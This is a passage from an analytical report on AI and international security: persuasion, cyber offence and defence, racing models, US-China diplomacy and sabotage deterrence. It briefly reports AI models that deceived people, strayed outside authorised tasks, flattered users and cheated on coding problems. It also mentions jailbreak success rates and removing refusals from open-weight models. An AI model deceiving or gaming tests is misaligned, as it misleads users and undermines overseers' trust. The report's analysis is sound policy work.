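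The results are consistent if AI persuades best when people choose to engage with an argument or an appeal. That would limit a small group, which first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. If it held 10,000 conversations in a country of 10 million voters, and each moved one voter by 21 points, the national average would move by about 0.02 points. A company whose assistant half the voters use could move the average by half a point, even with the weak covert method.

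So AI's ability to persuade is poor evidence that small groups will gain more political influence than companies or states. It could be more useful to criminals, who need to convince only a few people to hand over a lot of money. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a network of fake dating apps that criminals built to cheat users.

### Whether defenders can catch up

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why the advantage in computer security can pass from attacker to defender as both sides invest more. An attacker can find more gaps by searching harder while defences are thin, but extra searching finds little once the defender has covered nearly all of them.

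In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
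| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Attackers gain until each side finds half of the flaws, and defenders gain after that. But an attacker often needs only one usable flaw, and the chance of having one barely falls until the defender finds almost all the flaws. Defenders therefore face a dangerous period before AI makes them much safer.

They can shorten it by getting the best models first. If the defender finds 99 percent of 100 flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker has 0.5 usable flaws on average. If those rates are reversed, the attacker has about 50. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, which let selected technology companies use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs before the public had access to such a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices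 After Mythos Test* reports Anthropic's statement that the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, some decades old.

AI can also fix software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43. Each task cost about $152 on average, close to the cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra attack in AISI's test.

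A software patch protects only the people who install it. Attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, then rush to attack anyone who has not installed it. Anthropic found criminals using Claude for this. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take offline any old system they cannot fix or monitor. A hospital that depends on such a system may be unable to fix it that quickly or take it offline.

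The time available to prepare depends on how soon anyone can download a model as good as the frontier models. Open-weight models trail by about four to seven months in hacking, and Haigh expects some to match GPT-6 Astra during 2027. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps, so the delay could be longer. Either way, a large organisation that takes two years to replace its old software will not be ready.

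Until then, safeguards on closed models provide some protection. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time, though the company may ban the user first. Anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and no company can cut off their access.

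Biological attacks are harder to defend against in this way, because a vaccine takes months to develop, test and produce, while a software company can send a fix to all its customers in a day. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may help. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

### Lone actors, gangs and states

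The evidence suggests that the gains from AI differ by kind of group. The trial covered only novices working alone, so the biology entries for organised and state-backed groups are inferred from Aum and from what such groups already have.

| | Lone actor | Organised group | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Can run campaigns that used to need a team | Can attack many more targets per member | Saves labour and replaces detected tools faster |
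| Biology | Small or no measured gain with 2025 models | Could gain most, if it has a laboratory but lacks good advice | Gains less, since it can already hire experts |
| Persuasion | Good at it, but reaches few people | Useful for fraud and recruitment | Can reach far more people |
| What AI does not provide | Money, materials, protection from arrest | Secrecy and good management | Freedom from retaliation |

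Lone hackers probably gain the most from AI relative to what they could do before. If a lone hacker went from one break-in a year to 20, and an intelligence agency went from 200 to 1,000, the hacker's total would grow twentyfold and the agency's fivefold. But the agency would add 800 break-ins and the hacker only 19. Fearon's prediction therefore looks right about relative gains in hacking but doubtful about the damage.

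States can also do more once they are inside a network than criminal gangs, which would mostly look for something to sell. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group used its access to copy mailboxes at companies that make drone components and to steal the software kit for a drone's vision system.

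Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic says this sign is no longer reliable, since a gang in South Korea and a Chinese espionage group can now use the same tool. A government that suffers a serious attack may therefore take longer to identify the attacker, and in a crisis it could retaliate against a rival for an attack by a few criminals.

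## Whether rivalry makes states and companies cut safety, and whether they can agree not to

Testing an AI model, guarding it against theft and fixing its faults all take time. A company or state that fears losing a race may skip some of this work. If a faulty or stolen model then causes a disaster, the winner may suffer along with everyone else.

### When haste pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each decides whether to develop AGI carefully or hastily, without knowing what the other will do. The first to develop it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either is hasty, both also lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or losing control of the AI. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If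 only one is careful, it comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. If both countries are careful, each can expect 7, the average of 10 and 4. A hasty country facing a careful one can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 8.2, minus c. So haste gains it 1.2 before c is subtracted. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c is 1 | Payoff if c is 2 |
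|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 7 | 7 |
| Hasty | Careful | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Careful | Hasty | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 6 | 5 |

When c is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 6 each, although they would get 7 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its word.

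When c is 2, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful, and to race if its rival races, since it will then suffer the harm either way. Mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that its rival will be too, which is the gain from haste divided by c (1.2/2). If c were 12, the threshold would be 10 percent, so countries need less trust when the shared danger is greater.

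The gain governments expect from haste depends on how large they believe the prize is. If they think the winner will dominate the world, they might put A at 100. The expected gain from haste is then 0.2 × 96, or 19.2, so both countries would race even if c were 15. If A was really 10, each would end up with −8 when it could have had 7. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage can therefore cause a dangerous race even if no such advantage exists.

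Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a nervous rival. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies and individuals who get more attention have reason to oversell it to attract investment.

By the same formula, there is less to gain from haste if a rival can copy most of a breakthrough within months, because B is then close to A. Raising B from 4 to 8 cuts the gain from haste to 0.4.

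### What the game leaves out

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they have simplified a great deal. In the basic game:

- the two countries are identical, know the same things and control their companies
- exactly one of them is certain to build AGI first
- haste always helps a country win and always adds danger
- one hasty country causes as much danger as two
- a catastrophe does not reduce the prize for winning

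Some of these assumptions make racing look more sensible than it is. If a second hasty country added to the danger, a country might do better to be careful even when its rival is hasty. In the example, this would be true if the added danger left the country worse off by more than 1.2.

The last assumption matters most if the catastrophe is losing control of the AI, because then nobody gets the prize. If haste by either country creates some risk that both end up with nothing, a country facing a careful rival should accept a risk of up to about 15 percent when A is 10, and up to about 27 percent when A is 100. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, similarly warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

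Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game, in which countries choose between care and haste each round until AGI arrives and earn something from their AI in the meantime. If careful development earns more, care is easier to sustain. But if hasty releases earn more, they can cause a race even when everyone agrees that haste is dangerous. With c at 2 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual care breaks down if haste earns only about 0.09 more per round. This may describe companies better than governments, because companies make money from each release.

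The longer game also lets countries punish a cheat by going back to racing. But the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

### More racers and more information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams choose how much safety work to skip. The team with the best combination of skill and haste wins, and a disaster becomes more likely the more safety work the winner skipped. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Greater enmity, meaning how much each team minds a rival winning, can also increase it. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and one another's abilities.

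Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that learning how close a race is can lead teams to take either more or less care over safety. Teams that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety, but a wide gap reduces the pressure because the leader has time to be careful and the follower is unlikely to win by hurrying. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

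These results complicate Sarah Kreps's argument in the RAND volume that a fast, open race could be safer than a slow, secretive one. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how advanced rivals are, and governments may misjudge one another in a crisis. Openness could correct exaggerated fears, but it could also reveal that the United States and China are nearly level. In that case, publishing test scores might make war by mistake less likely but careless development more likely.

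Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will misjudge a danger. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 40 percent. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those could afford to build a frontier model today.

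### What companies have done

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and contributor to the RAND volume, argued in 2025 that companies were already cutting corners on safety. Outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better procedures explained some of the time saved, but Brundage argued that if they explained all of it, companies would also be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and coding assistants from several companies cheated on the problems people gave them.

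OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. When c is 2 in the game, a country should likewise be careful only while it expects its rivals to be careful.

OpenAI and Anthropic showed more restraint in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

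OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long. A model that deceives its users would also have been a poor product. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model with serious faults, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay while a competitor pulled ahead.

Anthropic's decisions probably cost more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could better filter out misuse, which presumably means giving up some sales. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

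Anthropic's training delay may have little effect on the field as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, which does not bind anyone else.

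Many people building AI want a wider agreement. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would address the main problem in the game, that a careful developer cannot be sure its rivals are being careful too.

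### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The game assumes that both countries badly want to be first, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China does. China has not put its AI work under the secrecy and controls of a nuclear weapons programme, and its leaders do not talk in public as if they were racing the United States to superintelligence. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes China as seeking wide global adoption of cheaper, open models. A country trying to protect a decisive lead would be unlikely to give good models away. Chan also testified to Congress that China's leaders are not aiming for AGI.

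Rendall and colleagues also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story that China is racing to superintelligence was created and promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. American technology companies benefit from that story because it gives them an argument against regulation. That benefit is a reason to check the companies' claims carefully, but it does not make the claims false.

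There is also evidence on the other side. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that its goal was to build superintelligence. Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks said a year later that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But a country that is behind might refuse simply because a freeze would keep it behind. The public silence of China's leaders is also weak evidence, since they would say little about a secret programme.

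Chinese companies are clearly competing to build better models, but the public evidence does not show that the government has organised a crash programme to build superintelligence. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some fairly advanced chips to China.

Even so, China could end up racing because the United States does. Suppose the American figures are still A = 10 and B = 4, with c at 1, but China values being first at only 5 and second at 4. China would prefer to be careful if the United States were too. But the United States does better by racing, and once it races, China gets 3.5 by racing and 3.3 by being careful. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

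### What the two governments have agreed

*China-US launch AI dialogue* describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. After that freeze, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (AFP, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*).

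The agreement became a little more specific when Xi visited Washington in September. The two sides arranged another meeting by November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November he said he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik (2026), *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

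Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. China's official account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer and says only that Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The new understanding would be broader but less firm than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

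None of this commits either country to developing AI more slowly or more carefully, but the warning channel is still useful because it requires little trust. A government whose AI has caused an accident abroad benefits from explaining the accident before the other government mistakes it for an attack.

Sharing test methods should also make both countries' models safer, but it could start a race by making haste less dangerous. If it reduced the loss from haste from 2 to 1, two countries that had been careful would start to race, and each one's payoff would fall from 7 to 6. If they were already racing, each one's payoff would rise from 5 to 6. Since companies in both countries are competing hard, sharing seems more likely to help than to hurt.

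The talks could also change what each government believes. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires both countries to judge that the danger outweighs the prize, and each to know that the other agrees. Xi took a small step in this direction when he said that the countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete (Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)), but governments can make such statements without giving anything up. A wider treaty also seems unlikely soon, because China wants the United Nations to take the lead, and Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

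### Slowing down by law

A government can solve the problem among its own companies by holding them all to the same rules. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In November he outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

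Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Amodei's company could pay for evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. But only a very rich company can train a frontier model, so the rules might not exclude many competitors. Other critics want to go much further, such as Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

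Trump objects that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The proposed wait would probably delay companies by less than its full length, because they would keep doing research with their older models. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, a company would spend a 90-day wait on work it could have done in 45 days, so it would fall roughly 45 days behind. That is about a fifth of America's average lead of seven months, and several waits a year could use up most of the lead.

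The wait would set companies back further as models improved. If a new model made research ten times faster, a 90-day wait would put the company 81 days behind, and in that time it could have done research that used to take more than two years. Companies would therefore feel the most pressure to skip the wait for the models that most needed checking. This is a good reason to pass the law before such models exist.

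Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a large lead and then use part of it for safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a clear leader has room to be careful, which gives this plan some support. But the United States would have to race to build the lead, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would then use the lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. They also doubt that China would remain passive while the lead grew.

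### Checking that a rival keeps its word

Sacks opposes an agreement with China partly because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". In the RAND volume, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why an agreement on AI is so hard to verify. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's aircraft or tanks. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. To check that a country was keeping its promises, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how it uses them. A rival could use that information to steal commercial secrets or find military weaknesses.

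AI could also make ordinary weapons harder to identify. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so it could look like a cargo ship. A company's farm drones might need only new software to scout for an army.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can choose to reverse some of this. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets looked much alike. Both militaries then moved their missiles into underground silos, while the space programmes kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

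They propose a "cartel" of leading AI states and companies that would do something similar for military AI. Members could digitally watermark military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and audit one another. Anyone who wanted the members' military AI would have to follow the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to large markets.

Such a cartel might reduce suspicion about particular weapons, but it would not limit how capable AI became, so its members could keep racing to build AGI. A watermark also identifies only the systems that a state chooses to mark. The proposal assumes that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, but a state that expected to pull far ahead would have less reason to join.

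Limits on computing might be easier to check. Kreps suggests countries could track compute, audit hardware and measure energy use without inspecting one another's software. A very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Some inspection would still be necessary, because satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

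A fixed limit on compute would also go out of date. If training became three times more efficient each year, the rate Aschenbrenner used, then after two years a country could obey the limit and still train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the limit was set. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then counting chips would no longer help. Sacks is therefore right that nobody can yet verify a complete agreement, but governments could probably check some limits on the largest training runs for a few years.

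### Making defeat less frightening

Countries would have less reason to race if losing were less dangerous. In the example with c at 1, raising B from 4 to 7 reduces the gain from haste from 1.2 to 0.6, which makes mutual care stable without any change in c. A leading state could raise B for its rivals by sharing the benefits of its AI or convincing them that it would not use its lead to destroy them.

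In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. Their main aim is to prevent an attack by a frightened rival, but the same reassurance could also weaken the rival's motive to race. A government can back its word with actions that would disadvantage a state with other intentions, or make the action its rival fears difficult or impossible. For example, it might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or change who decides how to use the models.

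A public promise is the simplest option but probably a weak one. It works because a government that breaks its word loses its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise and break it once it was strong enough.

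A rival that trusts the current president also has to consider that the next one may want different things, and that great power may change what a government wants. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly and that people believe actions more than words, so a state that races hard will struggle to reassure anyone.

But partial reassurance can be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 percent chance that it would then try to destroy their government. The overall chance of such an attempt is 10 percent. If American actions reduced the 40 percent to 20 percent, the overall chance would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough for Chinese leaders to accept a slower pace.

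The promise may not have to last long either. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, in which case it needs reassurance only until then. If catching up took a year or two, a single president might be able to keep the promise throughout.

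## Whether fear of falling behind could lead to attack

A leading state's promise of restraint is hard to believe because the leader will later be strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. War harms both sides, so both would do better to make a deal. But a state that is falling behind and expects its rival to break the deal may choose to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon set out this argument in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that several seemingly different causes of war share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

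### When a declining state would fight

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. The total, including all future years, is then worth 10. The winner of a war would keep everything permanently, but the war would destroy 20 percent of it, so winning is worth 8. A state with a 60 percent chance of winning can expect 4.8 from fighting now.

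To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most this year's entire benefit, which is 1. Next year it will be stronger and will offer only enough to stop the declining state from fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 40 percent by then, it will get 40 percent of 8, or 3.2, which is worth 2.88 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 3.88 to the declining state, which does better to fight. In general, peace is worth at most 1 plus 7.2 times next year's chance of winning, so the declining state fights if it expects that chance to fall below about 53 percent.

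The same decline need not cause a war if it takes longer. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by five points a year and reaches 40 percent after four years, the rising state can offer it enough each year to make peace the better choice. So a seven-month lead in AI is less dangerous if it adds to a state's power over a decade than if it does so all at once.

War also becomes less attractive as it becomes more destructive. The table keeps the chance of winning now at 60 percent.

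| Share of the prize that war destroys | Value of winning | Value of fighting now | Fights if next year's chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 4.8 | 53% |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 44% |
| 80% | 2 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.6 | Never |

The last row resembles a war between nuclear powers. The third row shows why the idea of a decisive strategic advantage is dangerous. A state that expected its chance of winning to drop to almost nothing would fight even if the war destroyed 80 percent of what it was fighting over.

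Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits this logic. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of the American navy's size to about 30 percent by 1944. Few of them thought Japan could win a long war, but waiting seemed worse to them. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

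### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state could stop a rival's AI programme without starting a full war, by hacking it, bribing or killing its researchers, or bombing its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and expecting this should deter every state from trying.

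Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. Those states could sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalating to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their plan would also keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups and keep the United States competitive. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other through the threat of such sabotage, will become the default as countries realise what is at stake.

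MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which both superpowers had second-strike capability. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the incentive to wait. During the Cold War, a government unsure whether an attack was coming could wait, because it would still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may face a superintelligence that can block its sabotage, so it has a reason to act early, even on poor information.

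### Whether the threat would work

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection.

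Even quite good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency has a 90 percent chance of raising the alarm if the rival is close and a 10 percent chance if it is not. An alarm would then be right only 32 percent of the time. If a state attacked after every alarm, about two attacks in three would hit an ordinary AI project.

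Governments would also have to decide what would trigger an attack. If they waited for an intelligence explosion to begin, they might have too little time to stop it. If they attacked whenever AI helped with AI research, they would have to attack already, since companies in both countries use AI this way. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in April 2025 that MAIM would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence.

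A third objection, from Rehman and colleagues, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can partly answer this with covert sabotage, which does not require hitting every target. An attacker might need only to corrupt the most important training run or cut off its electricity. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists energy infrastructure as a possible target. Starting with small attacks also makes false alarms less harmful, because spoiling an ordinary training run does much less damage than bombing the building where it runs.

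But small attacks probably don't delay a rival for long. If a company is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by three, it is still four months ahead, so the attacker has to keep attacking. If each operation had an independent 20 percent chance of exposure, the victim would have a 67 percent chance of discovering at least one of five. The company could also hide its most important work or spread it over several sites.

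After discovering an attack, the victim has to work out who did it. Mueller notes that nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but that a state might hide its role in a hack or an assassination. Attacks that are easy to hide may also do less damage. In seven *Infinite Potential* games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, former officials and others played American policymakers facing a Chinese campaign to stir up public anger about AI, followed by physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. The attacks were part of the scenario, so the games are evidence about how a government might cope with them, not about how likely they are.

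Even a victim that identified the attacker might find it hard to choose a punishment. Mueller warns that damaging the attacker's AI industry in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it has less to lose there than its rival does. The attacker might not believe a threat of harsher punishment, such as a missile strike, because carrying it out could start a war.

The objections have different implications for the risk of war. If sabotage is difficult, states have less reason to try it, and MAIM fails as a deterrent without necessarily causing a war. The greater danger is that governments believe sabotage will work when it won't. Rehman and colleagues feared that the two sides would watch each other's AI development so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

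*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a game. A single round is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country chooses sabotage. In Root's model, repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do pre-emptive strikes and AI "wonder weapons". Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse by terrorists or loss of control.

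MAIM is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary by making everyone expect it, yet in Root's basic game, both countries expect sabotage and carry it out anyway. But this result depends on the payoffs. If sabotage carried a serious risk of nuclear war, leaving a rival alone could become the better choice.

### A long period of doubt or a sudden jump

Kreps and Brundage disagree about which kind of race is more likely to end in an attack. Kreps fears a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so she prefers a fast, open race. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety frighten another into doing the same. From 1945 to 1962, deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because it is harder to inspect than missiles.

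Kreps also hopes AGI itself could help prevent wars. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and could agree on common methods to make their forecasts comparable. She accepts that a government might trust a wrong forecast too much, or distrust any forecast that a rival helped produce.

Brundage thinks the speed of change is itself the danger. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, set up hotlines and hold talks between their militaries. In AI, a company's position can change within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to attack on incomplete information.

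They mostly worry about different causes of war. Fearon's 1995 article distinguished wars caused by commitment problems from wars that happen because states hide or exaggerate their strength. Kreps's proposal addresses the second kind. If a government can see that its rival is still years from AGI, it has no reason to attack out of misplaced fear. But in the example above, both states know the odds exactly, and the declining one still fights if its chance of winning is about to drop from 60 to 40 percent. In that case, openness would only confirm that the state is right to fear the decline.

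Kreps and Brundage also expect AI to progress at very different speeds. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so even a faster race might give governments a decade or more to adjust. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The commitment problem is more urgent if he is roughly right about the pace, while Kreps's concern about prolonged uncertainty matters more if progress takes decades. An open race that spread gains in power over many years would satisfy both of them better than a secret or sudden one.

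Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Such a war could start even if neither government wanted one. Mueller is more sceptical that wars start by accident, and thinks the historical evidence is against the idea. But past leaders usually had time to decide, and automated military responses would leave them less.

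A recent incident shows how an error could begin to spread. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, summarising an article in The National Interest, reports that on 26 September 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and claimed that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but senior officials had time to check the claim and learned that it was false.

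### What leaders believe

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than how close anyone really is to AGI. Even if Fearon is right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power, a government that disagreed might still attack.

Leaders' beliefs about how bad it would be to fall behind can greatly change how much risk of nuclear war they should accept to sabotage a rival, even if the rival's technology is the same. Suppose a state's present position is worth 5 to it, nuclear war is worth 0, and sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preserving the present position. If leaders think falling behind would leave them with only 1, sabotage without escalation is worth 3 on average, so they should be willing to run up to a 67 percent risk of nuclear war. If they think falling behind would leave them with 4, they should accept at most 11 percent.

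Many Americans made such a mistake after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. They believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States was ahead. That belief helped to drive an arms build-up but did not lead to a preventive attack, so a false fear is not enough by itself to start a war.

Chinese leaders show little sign of holding the most dangerous belief today. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. Mueller adds that China might be content for the United States to reach AGI first if China expected to copy the technology and use it better. An attack would then damage the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

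The state that is ahead could also attack. A government that had just built AGI might strike a rival's programme to make its lead permanent. The commitment problem usually describes a state that is already declining, but a leading state may also fear that it will decline once others catch up.

### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. If Chinese leaders thought American AI would soon make an invasion impossible, they would have a reason to invade earlier. Fear of falling behind could make American leaders less willing to compromise over the island.

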